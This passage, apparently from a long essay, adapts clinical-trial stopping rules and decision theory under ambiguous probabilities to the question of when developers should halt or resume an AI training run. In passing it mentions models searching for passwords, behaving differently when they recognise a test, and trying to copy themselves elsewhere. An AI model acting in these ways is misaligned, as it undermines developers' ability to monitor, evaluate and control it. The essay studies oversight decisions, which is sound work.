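Each look includes all the earlier patients, so the looks are not independent and false alarms build up more slowly than in the checkpoint example. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, simulated 10,000 trials comparing equally good treatments. With five looks at the 0.05 threshold, about 14% of the trials produced a false alarm, compared with 23% for five independent checks. The epidemiologist Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that ten looks would raise the rate to nearly 20%. According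 to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, he showed that a threshold of 0.0107 at each look would return it to 5%.

Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold at every look, while Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that is extremely strict at first and then relaxes. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the p-values needed to stop a trial with five planned looks:

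| Rule | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0085 | 0.0228 | 0.0417 |

Both rules keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Pocock's makes early stopping easier, but a trial with five looks may need up to 20% more patients to keep the same chance of detecting a real difference. A final p-value of 0.03 would also not count as significant, even though it would have if nobody had looked earlier. The O'Brien–Fleming rule largely avoids both problems by making it very hard to stop at the beginning.

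Skovlund applied both rules to an existing trial of the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, as if its investigators had planned three looks. After four years, 22 of 140 patients on tamoxifen had relapsed, compared with 34 of 126 in the control group, for a p-value of 0.0114. Pocock's threshold for three looks is 0.022, so his rule would have stopped the trial. The first O'Brien–Fleming threshold is 0.0006, so that rule would have kept it going until the next look at seven years. The extra three years would have given a more precise estimate of the benefit but delayed the news for patients who could have used the drug.

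### Stopping for harm, benefit or futility

DeMets and colleagues think a committee should usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. In one of their examples, a trial of the drug metoprolol for heart failure, the boundary for benefit was 3.5 standard errors at every early look. A standard error measures how much a result varies by chance, and about two of them correspond to a p-value of 0.05. The boundary for harm started at 2.6 standard errors and fell to 2.3 by the end. Drugs of this type were already well established as a treatment after heart attacks, but doctors had feared that they might harm patients with heart failure.

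How much the boundaries should differ depends on how widely the treatment is already used. If a drug is new, the committee can stop the trial on fairly weak evidence of harm and patients can try something else. If doctors already prescribe it widely, weak evidence may not change their minds, so stopping too soon could leave many more people taking a harmful drug.

A trial can also stop for *futility*, when it has little chance of showing a benefit even if it runs to the end. Committees estimate this chance, called conditional power, from the results so far. A finding of futility does not show that the treatment is harmful. In a trial of the heart drug vesnarinone, the committee let the trial continue well after a benefit had become extremely unlikely, partly because an earlier trial had reported 13 deaths on the drug and 33 on placebo. By the end, 292 patients had died on the higher dose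 and 242 on placebo. Continuing gave doctors a clearer answer, but it also kept patients on the drug for longer.

Stopping at the first bad sign can be a mistake too. Early in a trial of atenolol, given after heart attacks, deaths on the drug exceeded deaths on placebo by two standard deviations. The committee let the trial continue, and atenolol eventually reduced deaths by 15% among the trial's 16,000 patients. DeMets and colleagues say that reversals this large are uncommon, but early results often drift back towards no difference. This is one reason they treat statistical boundaries as guidelines rather than absolute rules.

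### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats die at about four times the rate of those without them. By the 1980s, doctors were prescribing drugs that suppressed the extra beats, believing they would save lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a trial of three such drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, to find out whether they did.

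DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describe the trial from the monitoring board's side. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient to find one that suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats, and then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a matching placebo. They planned to enrol 4,400 patients and to test only whether the drugs reduced sudden deaths. Before enrolment began in 1987, the board asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added an advisory boundary for harm, which it did not expect to need.

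In September 1988, the board saw results for two groups of about 570 patients each, labelled only X and Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other. The board took no action and chose not to learn which group was which, because the 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number expected in the trial. The difference became more extreme over the next few months, and in March 1989 the board learned that the excess deaths were among patients taking the drugs. In April it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide.

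| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden cardiac deaths by April 1989 | 33 | 9 |
| All deaths by April 1989 | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Final count, including cardiac arrests that patients survived | 63 of 755 | 26 of 743 |

The trial had recorded only about 15% of the sudden deaths it was designed to observe, but the results had crossed the boundary for harm. Many people outside the trial were taking the same drugs, so the board also had to consider whether the evidence would persuade their doctors. Regulators and the public were alerted quickly, and the investigators published a preliminary report as soon as they could assemble the data.

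The September split of 3 to 19 would have crossed the board's boundary, but clinics had not yet reported every death. When late reports came in, the September figures became 10 and 22, which would not have crossed it. If the drugs had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 19 would have had about a 1 in 1,200 chance, and one at least as uneven as 10 to 22 about a 1 in 20 chance. If the board had stopped the trial in September, it would have been right about the drugs, but the late reports would then have weakened its evidence.

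The board let the moricizine part continue because few of those patients had died and the results slightly favoured the drug. It also asked for a placebo group during the first two weeks of treatment, a period in which every patient had until then received a drug. By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly during those two weeks, and the board recommended ending the moricizine part as well.

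All three drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, as doctors had intended. Doctors had treated this as a *surrogate* for survival, meaning a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. The trial showed that the drugs reduced survival, when doctors had expected them to improve it.

### Why early results look too strong

When a trial stops early because the treatment seems to work, its results usually overstate the benefit. The estimated benefit moves up and down by chance as patients enter the trial, and it is most likely to cross the boundary for stopping when chance has pushed it up.

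Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that studied the same questions but had not. A treatment's relative risk is the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials found that a treatment reduced deaths by 20%, the stopped trials would typically find a reduction of about 43%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 deaths or other outcome events. After accounting for the number of events, the gap remained even in trials with a formal stopping rule.

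Several statisticians objected in letters to the journal, published as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor argued that Bassler and colleagues had sorted trials by their results and then compared the results, which would produce a gap even if the trials as a whole were unbiased. This objection seems right about the 0.71 ratio. Bassler and colleagues replied that comparing the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, still gives a ratio of 0.85. In another letter, Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming accepted that stopped trials tend to overestimate benefits, but said that statisticians can correct for this and that overestimation is no reason to keep giving patients an inferior treatment.

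Simulations avoid the dispute because the true effect is known. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials and examined those that crossed a boundary for benefit halfway through. The true reduction in risk was about two-thirds of the apparent one, but the treatment was harmful in fewer than 1% of the stopped trials. This suggests that trials stopped early for benefit often misjudge the size of the effect but are rarely wrong about its direction. However, they assumed that only about 5% of new drugs do harm. Where harmful systems are more common, a larger share of the apparent successes would be harmful.

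The same reasoning applies when developers stop because of misbehaviour. Under Wald's test, developers halt the run after three incidents in 22 trials. The observed rate is 14%, even if the model's true rate is only 3%. Halting would be the right decision, but 14% would be a poor estimate of how often the model misbehaves.

This can also make a rollback look more successful than it was. Suppose the developers return to an earlier checkpoint, change the training tasks and run 22 more trials. If the true rate is still 3%, they have a 51% chance of seeing no incidents. They should therefore judge the repair by a new test with its own error rates, not by whether the model does better than it did when the alarm went off.

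### From trials to training checkpoints

Some medical practices transfer easily. Before seeing any results, developers can decide how many checks to run and what evidence would halt the run. They can give that decision to people who do not profit from finishing the model, and have those people in place before training starts. The arrhythmia trial's board needed its boundary for harm at the first meeting where it saw results. Developers also need complete records, since late incident reports can distort the evidence, as late reports of deaths did.

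A half-trained model has no outside users, like a drug that nobody yet prescribes, so by the reasoning of DeMets and colleagues, fairly modest evidence of harm should be enough to halt it. A false alarm also does less harm than in medicine, because developers can pause the run and test again, whereas stopping a trial by mistake may permanently damage a useful drug's reputation. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate and an alarm led only to a second, independent test with the same rate, the chance of two false alarms at the same checkpoint would be 0.25%. Over twenty checkpoints, the chance of wrongly abandoning a good run would fall from 64% to about 5%, although there would still be many short pauses.

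Combining evidence from different checkpoints is harder because training changes the model between them, whereas a drug stays the same as patients join a trial. Wald's test assumes a constant rate of misbehaviour. Suppose the model passes 111 trials early on and later starts misbehaving. If the developers kept multiplying the old ratio, they would need five incidents in quick succession to reach 18, instead of three. They could restart the ratio at 1 for each checkpoint, or reset it to 1 whenever it falls below 1, as some quality-control tests do. Either method would detect a late change sooner, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the developers would have to raise the upper bound.

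Wald's calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. One patient's death usually has little effect on another's, but a hundred trials of a model may be small variations on the same task. If three incidents share a badly worded instruction, they may reveal only one quirk, and multiplying by 3 for each incident would then greatly overstate the evidence. Likewise, 111 clean trials of one kind of task are weak evidence about the model's behaviour on other kinds. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, whereas recognising a trial does not change how a patient's heart responds.

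The two kinds of test differ most in what they measure. The arrhythmia trial counted deaths, an outcome whose importance nobody disputed, and had a clear answer within two years of enrolling its first patient. Developers count incidents such as password searches, which are a surrogate for long-run value, as extra heartbeats were for survival. Doctors could discover that their surrogate had misled them because deaths followed soon enough to compare the two groups. A stopping rule can control how often developers misjudge the rate of password searches, but it cannot show whether that rate is a good guide to long-run value.

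## How aversion to unknown probabilities changes learning over time

Developers who know how often good and bad systems misbehave can use Wald's test to decide when to stop collecting evidence. Developers who hold a set of probabilities must revise the whole set as evidence comes in, and which probability gives the worst case may change. As a result, they may turn down free evidence, search for too long or stop too soon.

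### Updating the whole committee

In the usual method, each committee member revises their own probability by Bayes' rule. The earlier test flags 80% of bad systems and 20% of good ones, so an alarm multiplies every member's odds that the system is bad by 4, and a clean result divides them by 4. An alarm therefore moves the range of probabilities from 0.1–0.5 to about 0.31–0.80, and a clean result moves it to about 0.03–0.20.

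After a clean result, every member's probability is below 0.4, so they all want to continue. After an alarm they still disagree, because continuing is worth +23 to the most optimistic member and −100 to the most pessimistic. A second, independent alarm would raise even the most optimistic member's probability to 0.64, and they would all want to abandon the run.

The pessimist's odds start at nine times the optimist's and stay nine times as high, because each result multiplies both by the same factor. Their probabilities come close together only when both are near 0 or near 1. This method keeps members that have predicted badly, while some other methods drop them. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) notes that theorists have not agreed on how to update beliefs that are not a single probability.

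### Evidence that widens the range

Sometimes evidence makes a set of probabilities wider whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose a colleague tosses a fair coin and a bent coin out of sight, and reports only whether they match. The bent coin might land heads with any probability b from 0 to 1. Before the report, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is exactly 0.5. If the coins match, it becomes

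0.5b / (0.5b + 0.5(1 − b)) = b

If they do not match, it becomes 1 − b. Since b could be anything from 0 to 1, either report turns an exact 0.5 into that whole range.

This is called *dilation*, which Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed in 1993. It happens here because nobody knows which way the evidence points. A match suggests that the fair coin landed heads if the bent coin favours heads, and tails if it favours tails. The 80/20 test does not cause dilation, because the whole committee agrees that an alarm is a bad sign. The same set can also dilate under one method of updating and not under another, as *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) emphasises.

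### Paying to avoid free evidence

Dilation can make someone who is averse to unknown probabilities prefer not to see evidence. Suppose we know from records that exactly 30% of comparable runs turned out badly, so continuing is worth +25. In half of those runs, the unfinished model wrote that it might be in a test. Nobody recorded whether those runs turned out badly more or less often than the rest, so the rate of bad runs in either group could be anything from 0 to 60%, as long as the two rates average 30%.

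Someone now offers to check, for free, which group the current model belongs to. Either answer would widen the developers' probability from 0.3 to a range of 0 to 0.6. Continuing is worth −50 at 0.6, so under the worst-case rule they would abandon the run and get 0. If nobody checks, they continue and expect +25. They would therefore pay up to 25 to prevent the check.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, use an example with the same structure, in which people bet on marbles from two urns. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld described similar cases in 2008. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that people with a set of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to their prediction. None of this contradicts Good's theorem, which assumes a single probability for each outcome.

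Epstein and Ji (2019), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, cite experiments in which some participants passed up chances to learn about an ambiguous urn, though learning had no visible downside. But the participants may have had reasons other than aversion to unknown probabilities, such as not wanting to make the effort.

Bradley and Steele accept that a rational person can have a set of probabilities, but doubt that paying to avoid free evidence could be worthwhile. So they replace the worst-case rule with a more permissive one, which rejects an option only if another is better under every probability in the set.

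Suppose a member thinks that all the bad runs were among the models that mentioned a test. If this member controlled the later decision, checking would be worth 50, because half the time it would reveal a good system worth 100, and otherwise the member would abandon the run. But the committee makes the decision, and under the permissive rule it might continue or abandon after either answer, so the member can only say that checking is worth between −25 and 50. Paying a little to avoid the check is worth just under 25, which is within that range, so neither option is clearly better.

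Bradley and Steele prove that the permissive rule never requires people to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes allows them to. They also argue that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities does better. However, the permissive rule often allows both continuing and abandoning, so a board would still need another way to choose.

### A search for a hidden flaw

In that example the developers could accept or refuse a single piece of evidence. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2024), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, study people who can keep searching for as long as they like, at a constant cost per unit of time. The world is in one of two states, and the searchers must eventually take one of two irreversible actions, each of which is right in a different state. The search can confirm only one of the states. For example, a theorist may prove a conjecture, but a week without a proof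 only makes it somewhat less likely to be true. The searchers update each member's probability by Bayes' rule and apply the worst-case rule at every moment.

Suppose the 80/20 test has raised an alarm, so the committee's range is now 0.31 to 0.80. The developers pause the run to look for a hidden flaw, which exists only if the system is bad. If they find it, they abandon the run. If they give up the search, they can resume the run, but in this example they cannot stop it again. Searching costs 2 a week and finds an existing flaw after five weeks on average, so the probability that an existing flaw is still hidden after t weeks is e^(−t/5).

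The model also requires that which state is better depends on the action. The original halted-run example fails this condition, because a good system leads to an outcome at least as good as a bad one does, whether the developers continue or abandon. The worst case is then always the highest probability that the system is bad. Developers who follow the worst-case rule therefore act exactly like someone with a single prior of 0.5, which the alarm raises to 0.80.

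The changed-baseline version, in which the system is needed for defence, meets the condition. If the developers continue, they are better off with a good system (0 instead of −150). If they abandon it, they are better off with a bad one (0 instead of −100), because no attack is coming. The following calculations use these payoffs.

If the system is good, the developers lose 2t by searching for t weeks and then resume. If it is bad, they either find the flaw or lose 150, and their expected result is −10 − 140e^(−t/5).

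| Longest search before resuming | If good | If bad | Worst case at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | −10 | −62 | −51 |
| 9 weeks | −18 | −33 | −30 |
| 12 weeks | −24 | −23 | −24 |
| 20 weeks | −40 | −13 | −32 |

A 12-week search has the best worst case, because its results are almost the same in both states. Developers who could commit to a plan at the start would choose this one.

### Why the search goes on too long

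After 12 weeks without finding a flaw, the committee members' probabilities that one exists have fallen to between 0.04 and 0.27. Under their plan, the developers should now resume. But the worst case for resuming is now −40, the value expected by the member at 0.27. Searching for up to eight more weeks has a worst case of −22, so under the worst-case rule the developers break their plan and keep searching.

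If a member with probability q is about to resume, searching a little longer finds a flaw at a rate of q/5 a week, and finding one saves 150. The benefit is therefore 30q a week and the cost is 2, so searching is worthwhile while q is above 1/15. The most optimistic member would stop after about nine weeks. Someone who started with a single best guess of 0.3, which the alarm raised to 0.63, would stop after about 16 weeks. The developers continue until even the most pessimistic member would stop, which takes about 20 weeks.

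The developers' plan changes because they judge it by different members at different times, although no member has changed their mind about how to search. At the start, a long search looks worst to the optimist, who thinks there is probably nothing to find. Near the end, resuming looks worst to the pessimist, who still fears that a flaw escaped. This is *dynamic inconsistency*, which means making a plan that one can foresee wanting to break.

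Auster and colleagues find that more ambiguity makes this late search longer and less responsive to the actual probability of a flaw. Someone with a single, accurate probability searches only briefly when a flaw is very unlikely. A highly ambiguity-averse searcher may search longest in those cases, because there is rarely a flaw to find and, considering the worst case, they can never dismiss the possibility of one.

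### Why it may stop too soon

Naive developers do not foresee this, so they plan to search for 12 weeks but search for 20. Sophisticated developers know that if they are still searching in week 12, they will go on until week 20, and they take this into account earlier.

Just after week 8, the range is 0.08 to 0.43. The remaining search would last up to 12 more weeks and be worth about −23 in either state. The optimist expects about −11 from resuming immediately, but the pessimist, at 0.43, expects −64, which is the worst case if the developers definitely resume. A firm decision to search therefore looks wrong to the optimist, while the pessimist would object to a firm decision to resume.

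In the model, the developers resolve this by leaving the decision to chance. In each short period they resume with a small probability, chosen so that their prospects stay equal in both states. Let v be the size of the loss they expect, and let s be the weekly rate at which they resume. If the system is good, resuming saves them v, so their prospects improve at a rate of sv. If it is bad, finding the flaw saves them v, at a rate of 1/5 a week, but resuming raises the loss from v to 150. Their prospects stay equal if

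sv = v/5 − s(150 − v), so s = v/750

When v is between 23 and 29, the committee randomly ends the search and resumes at a rate of 3–4% a week. In this example, the random stopping begins in week 4, when the optimist first prefers resuming to the search ahead, and ends in week 9. If the committee finds no flaw, there is about a 17% chance that it resumes during that period. That would be earlier than any member would resume alone, since even the optimist would search for nine weeks if in sole charge. If the committee has not resumed by week 9, the search lasts until week 20.

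The random stops improve the worst case at the start only slightly, from −32 to −31, while a binding 12-week deadline would improve it to −24.

Randomising the decision protects the developers only if they judge their plan before seeing the result. If they expect to judge each outcome by its own worst case, randomising gains them nothing. Auster and colleagues show that early stopping can still occur without randomisation when payoffs are symmetric between the two states. The developers stop at one particular point, although they would search just before and just after it.

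Both patterns appear not only when a search gives an all-or-nothing answer, but also when evidence arrives gradually and can point either way. There is less direct evidence that people behave this way. Auster and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which indecisive people also tended to be impulsive, which fits the model but does not test it. The model also assumes that searchers know how quickly they would find a flaw. If a system's flaws are well hidden, a week of searching without finding one is weaker evidence that the system is sound than this calculation suggests.

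### Making the set consistent

Other economists remove the inconsistency by restricting which sets of probabilities people may use. Epstein and Schneider require the set to be *rectangular*, which means that if you combine any member's probabilities for the next piece of evidence with any other member's probabilities for what follows, the result is also in the set. Epstein and Schneider prove that people who use the worst-case rule at every stage are dynamically consistent if and only if their set is rectangular and they update each member by Bayes' rule.

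Adding the missing combinations makes any set rectangular, but they may contradict what people know. Epstein and Schneider illustrate this with Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose everyone also knows that between 15 and 45 balls are black. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, and a bet on "red or yellow" wins with probability at least 1/2, so the worst-case rule selects "black or yellow".

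Suppose that, after the draw, people will first hear whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, red has a probability of at least 0.4 and black of at least 0.33, so they will prefer "red or yellow". Whatever they hear, they will like "red or yellow" at least as much as the other bet, although they prefer the other bet now.

The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one removes this conflict. But it allows the probability of red to be anything from 0.2 to 0.56, even though people know that a third of the balls are red. It also reverses the first choice, which the worst-case rule was meant to explain, because "black or yellow" now has a worst-case probability of 0.44 and "red or yellow" has one of 0.5.

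Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that consistency is problematic in this example, but they think it is natural in many other settings, including much of economics and finance, where people form beliefs about one step at a time. The set also depends on the order in which people will learn things. If they were going to learn first whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular.

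In the search for a flaw, the smallest rectangular set lets developers be as doubtful as the optimist about finding anything next week and as worried as the pessimist about what they would release. They would plan from the start to search for almost 20 weeks and would keep to that plan, so the inconsistency disappears, but only because they accept the long search at the outset. Their worst case at the start also falls from −32 to −38, because no single member of the original committee is both that doubtful and that worried.

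Frank Riedel's 2009 work on stopping problems also uses rectangular sets, as do Epstein and Ji. This makes the problems easier to solve, because one probability in the set is the worst case throughout and the solution can be worked out backwards from the end, as with a single probability. Epstein and Ji find that when people can study Ellsberg's unknown urn before betting, it can be best to learn nothing. They also find that people testing two hypotheses should stop if stopping is best under every probability in the original set, but that stopping can also be best overall when continuing is best under each of those probabilities.

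Epstein and Ji defend their approach as advice. They see no reason to recommend a rule that leads people to make inconsistent plans and then outmanoeuvre their future selves. This is a fair objection to using the worst-case rule on an unrestricted set. However, a board also needs to justify adding probabilities it knows to be false just to make its plans consistent.

Huang and Yu (2021) point out in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* that a board that gives some weight to the best case, as in Hurwicz's rule, can be inconsistent even with rectangular sets. In their example about when to carry out an investment project, people who are more averse to ambiguity stop sooner, because stopping ends their exposure to the uncertainty. Whether ambiguity aversion lengthens or shortens a wait therefore depends on which option is exposed to the unknown probabilities.

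### Fixing the conditions for resuming in advance

Under these models, developers have a reason to set the conditions for resuming before a pause begins. In the search example, a binding deadline improves the worst case by 8, far more than clever planning does without a deadline. This reason applies only when continuing and halting could both do harm. With the original payoffs, developers who follow the worst-case rule would plan to search for 20 weeks and still agree with that plan in week 20.

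A condition such as "resume when nobody on the committee is seriously worried" does not solve the problem, because it lets the most pessimistic member decide the date. The developers would have to specify how long they will search, what they will count as a flaw and what they will do if they find none. Someone outside the search should probably enforce those terms, since the people running it will want to extend it.

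A drawback of the deadline is that it forces the developers to resume in week 12 while one competent member puts the probability of a flaw at 0.27. That member would have chosen a 20-week search from the beginning, so they are not being weak-willed. The deadline is better understood as a compromise between members who want nine weeks and members who want 20, agreed before anyone knows what the search will find. If the loss of 150 represented a catastrophe, many boards would refuse to bind themselves to resume, and they would then have to accept the drawbacks of a longer search.

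Committing in advance also removes the reason to avoid free evidence. In the example of the models that mentioned a test, the developers could agree to continue regardless of which group the model belonged to. Checking the model's group would then leave the plan's value at +25, so they would have no reason to prevent the check. They might find a better plan that uses the result.

Any such commitment needs an exception for surprises. Epstein and Ji say that people should stick to a consistent plan only until something unforeseen happens, and then reconsider. A board could abuse this by calling every disappointment a surprise, so it should list beforehand the kinds of discovery that would reopen the decision. The list might include an attempt by the model to copy itself elsewhere, but not twelve weeks without finding a flaw, because the plan already allowed for that.

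## When the sign of the long-run value cannot be settled

Developers can sometimes find out whether a model has a hidden flaw by searching for it, but no search will show how the finished system affects people two centuries from now. The halted-run example uses +100 and −150 for the whole long run. Developers who tried to estimate such figures could cover only the effects they can trace, perhaps for the next twenty years. Some philosophers argue that later effects matter far more and that nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad.

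### The cluelessness argument

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman turned this ignorance into an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out his premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Actions that affect who is born have vast effects that nobody can foresee.
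2. Many of the most important actions affect who is born, and countless trivial actions help to cause them.
3. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.
4. According to consequentialism, the right action is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether an important action is right.

Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false because it would leave us unsure whether Hitler was wrong to start the Holocaust, when we are sure he was. Developers have a problem even if they don't accept his conclusion. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so other theories face the difficulty too.

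Greaves thinks the distant effects of an action do not fade. Someone who stops to help an old woman cross the road delays other people by a few seconds, and a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives. Everything that child does is then a further effect of the help. We also cannot count on the good and bad effects to cancel out. If 10,000 later effects were each worth +1 or −1 at random, their total would on average be about 80 away from zero, and that distance would grow with the number of effects.

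People who choose by expected value do not need to know the total. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator a century later, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. Greaves gives the two stories equal probability, so they do not change the difference in expected value between helping and walking past. She calls this *simple cluelessness* and considers it harmless.

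Greaves's reasoning relies on a version of the principle of insufficient reason, which can reverse a decision when the possibilities are listed differently. She accepts that the unrestricted principle leads to contradictions, but thinks some restricted version must be right because medical statistics depends on one. Yim's *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

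*Complex cluelessness* arises when there are reasons to expect one option's unforeseen effects to be systematically better than another's, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out mosquito nets. The nets save children, which probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both for and against a larger population. Similarly, a finished AI system might teach engineers how to make the next one safer, or it might put great power in a few hands. These arguments are about different things, so they do not cancel as mirror-image pairs would.

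Greaves is unsure how much this should trouble anyone. Choosing a job or having a child meets the same conditions, and most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019) goes further in *Maximal cluelessness*. He argues that a donor who cares only about the total good need not prefer the net charity, which saves a young child's life for about $4,500, to one that spends about $7,500 on average to grant a sick child's wish. He uses a set of probabilities and the permissive rule from the previous section, which rejects an option only if another is better under every probability in the set. On one estimate he cites, cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, and nobody knows whether the nets raise or lower that risk.

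He admits that he cannot prove the set must be wide enough for this conclusion, and he is inclined to think that the nets are better. But he lacks a decision theory that gives this answer without overstating how much we know.

### A term that swamps the table

Suppose the original payoffs cover only the effects the developers can trace. Let L be the expected value of everything else that follows from continuing instead of abandoning. Continuing is then worth 100 − 250q + L.

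L can be large even if the run only slightly affects the future. If a good long-run future is worth 1,000,000, and continuing could raise or lower its probability by up to one in a thousand, L lies between −1,000 and +1,000.

| Value of continuing | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = −1,000 | −925 | −975 | −1,025 |
| L = 0 | +75 | +25 | −25 |
| L = +1,000 | +1,075 | +1,025 | +975 |

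Moving q from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the result by 100, while moving L across its range changes it by 2,000. Even a perfect test of whether the system is good or bad in the original sense would not settle whether to halt it, because continuing would be worth between −900 and +1,100 with a good system and between −1,150 and +850 with a bad one.

The term outweighs the rest of the table only because committee members disagree about L. Under simple cluelessness, the actual long-run effect might be +1,000 or −1,000, but every member would expect 0, so the original table would still apply.

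The earlier rules for unknown probabilities give an answer, but the developers cannot rely on it. The worst-case rule selects abandoning, which is worth 0, because continuing could be worth −1,025. But as in the changed-baseline example, describing the problem differently reverses the choice. If the developers attach L to abandoning instead, with the opposite sign, the worst case is −25 for continuing and −1,000 for abandoning, so the rule selects continuing.

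The largest regret over the set is 1,025 for continuing and 1,075 for abandoning, so minimising the largest regret narrowly favours continuing. If the upper bound on L were +940 instead of +1,000, it would favour abandoning, and nobody could justify choosing one of those bounds over the other.

### Unranked options and the default

In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), the economist Truman Bewley proposed a theory that does not require people to rank every pair of options. As under the permissive rule, one option ranks above another only if it is better under every probability in the set.

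Continuing and abandoning are then unranked, because the value of continuing minus the value of abandoning ranges from −1,025 to +1,075. A refund of 5 for abandoning would shift the range to −1,030 to +1,070 and leave them unranked. Every member would prefer to abandon only if the refund exceeded 1,075.

Greaves considers what people in this position are permitted to do. If they may choose either option, they have no more reason to worry than Buridan's ass had when choosing between two equally good piles of hay, which seems too comfortable. If they may choose neither, whatever they do is wrong, so they might as well pick arbitrarily. She finds it more promising to say that one option may be required and the other forbidden, with no fact that settles which is which. This fits the discomfort people feel but gives them no more guidance.

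A run has to be either on or off, so Bewley adds an assumption of *inertia*, under which people keep to the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. On the same evidence, a running system therefore keeps running and a paused one stays paused, so whoever sets the default in effect makes the decision. A company that starts training before its board meets will need unanimity to stop, whereas OpenAI's rule of pausing when staff cannot clear an alert makes halting the default.

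Inertia does have an advantage. People who move freely between unranked options could give up "abandon with a refund of 5" for "continue", and later give up "continue" for "abandon without a refund", leaving them 5 worse off than when they started. People who move only to an option they prefer cannot make this mistake.

There can be other good reasons to keep the status quo. *Rational Status Quo* (Gilboa and Wang, 2018) describes people who keep their current choice as long as no rival theory fits past cases as well as the theory that this choice is the best one. Developers training a model unlike any before it have few past cases to go on.

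Keeping to the default can also reflect a bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. In the group with reliable service, 60% wanted to keep it and fewer than 6% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58% wanted to keep what they had and fewer than 6% chose the more reliable service.

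Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If people think that increasing or decreasing some quantity would be bad, they should explain why its present value is better than those on either side. Few values are, so without an explanation we should suspect the bias. For example, a board that rejects both reducing and increasing the computing power a training run uses each week should have a reason for keeping the current amount.

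The run can only be on or off, but the board can still ask a similar question. If a power cut had stopped the run last night, would we restart it? A board that follows Bewley's rule would not, even though it would have let the run continue if the power had stayed on.

Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of changing over can justify the status quo. That does not explain the choice here, because neither a restarting cost of 10 nor a refund of 5 would make the committee agree. A better defence is that their test is aimed at people who judge both changes to be bad, while Bewley's board judges only that neither is clearly better. Bostrom and Ord also note that the test is less definite for large changes, and halting a run altogether is a large change. The board may therefore not be irrational, but it should admit that its choice rests on the default and not on anything it knows about the system.

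### Turning down a certain gain

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga raised a different objection to choosing with a set of probabilities. Mogensen presents it as two bets offered in quick succession. Suppose the probability that a system's long-run effects are good could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Bet A pays 15 if the effects are bad and loses 10 if they are good. Bet B pays 15 if they are good and loses 10 if they are bad.

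Each bet alone has an expected value between −7.5 and +12.5, so the permissive rule lets people decline it. But if they decline both, they get nothing, whereas taking both would have gained them 5 whatever happened. With inertia, people who consider the bets one at a time are bound to decline both.

Someone with a single probability never rejects both bets, because the two expected values always add up to 5, so at least one bet is worth taking. Elga concluded that people should have exact probabilities.

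One reply is to judge the sequence as a whole. Taking both bets is better than declining both under every probability, so people who choose a plan in advance will rule out declining both. They have to accept that a series of permissible choices can add up to an impermissible one. Another reply is to use the worst-case rule and reason backwards. Someone who has taken A will take B, which guarantees 5, while someone who has declined A will decline B, so it is better to take A. Mogensen thinks this rule is too pessimistic to be rationally required. It can also lead people to pay to avoid free evidence. Planning the whole sequence seems the better reply for a board, as long as the board knows which choices are coming.

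### Setting the long run aside

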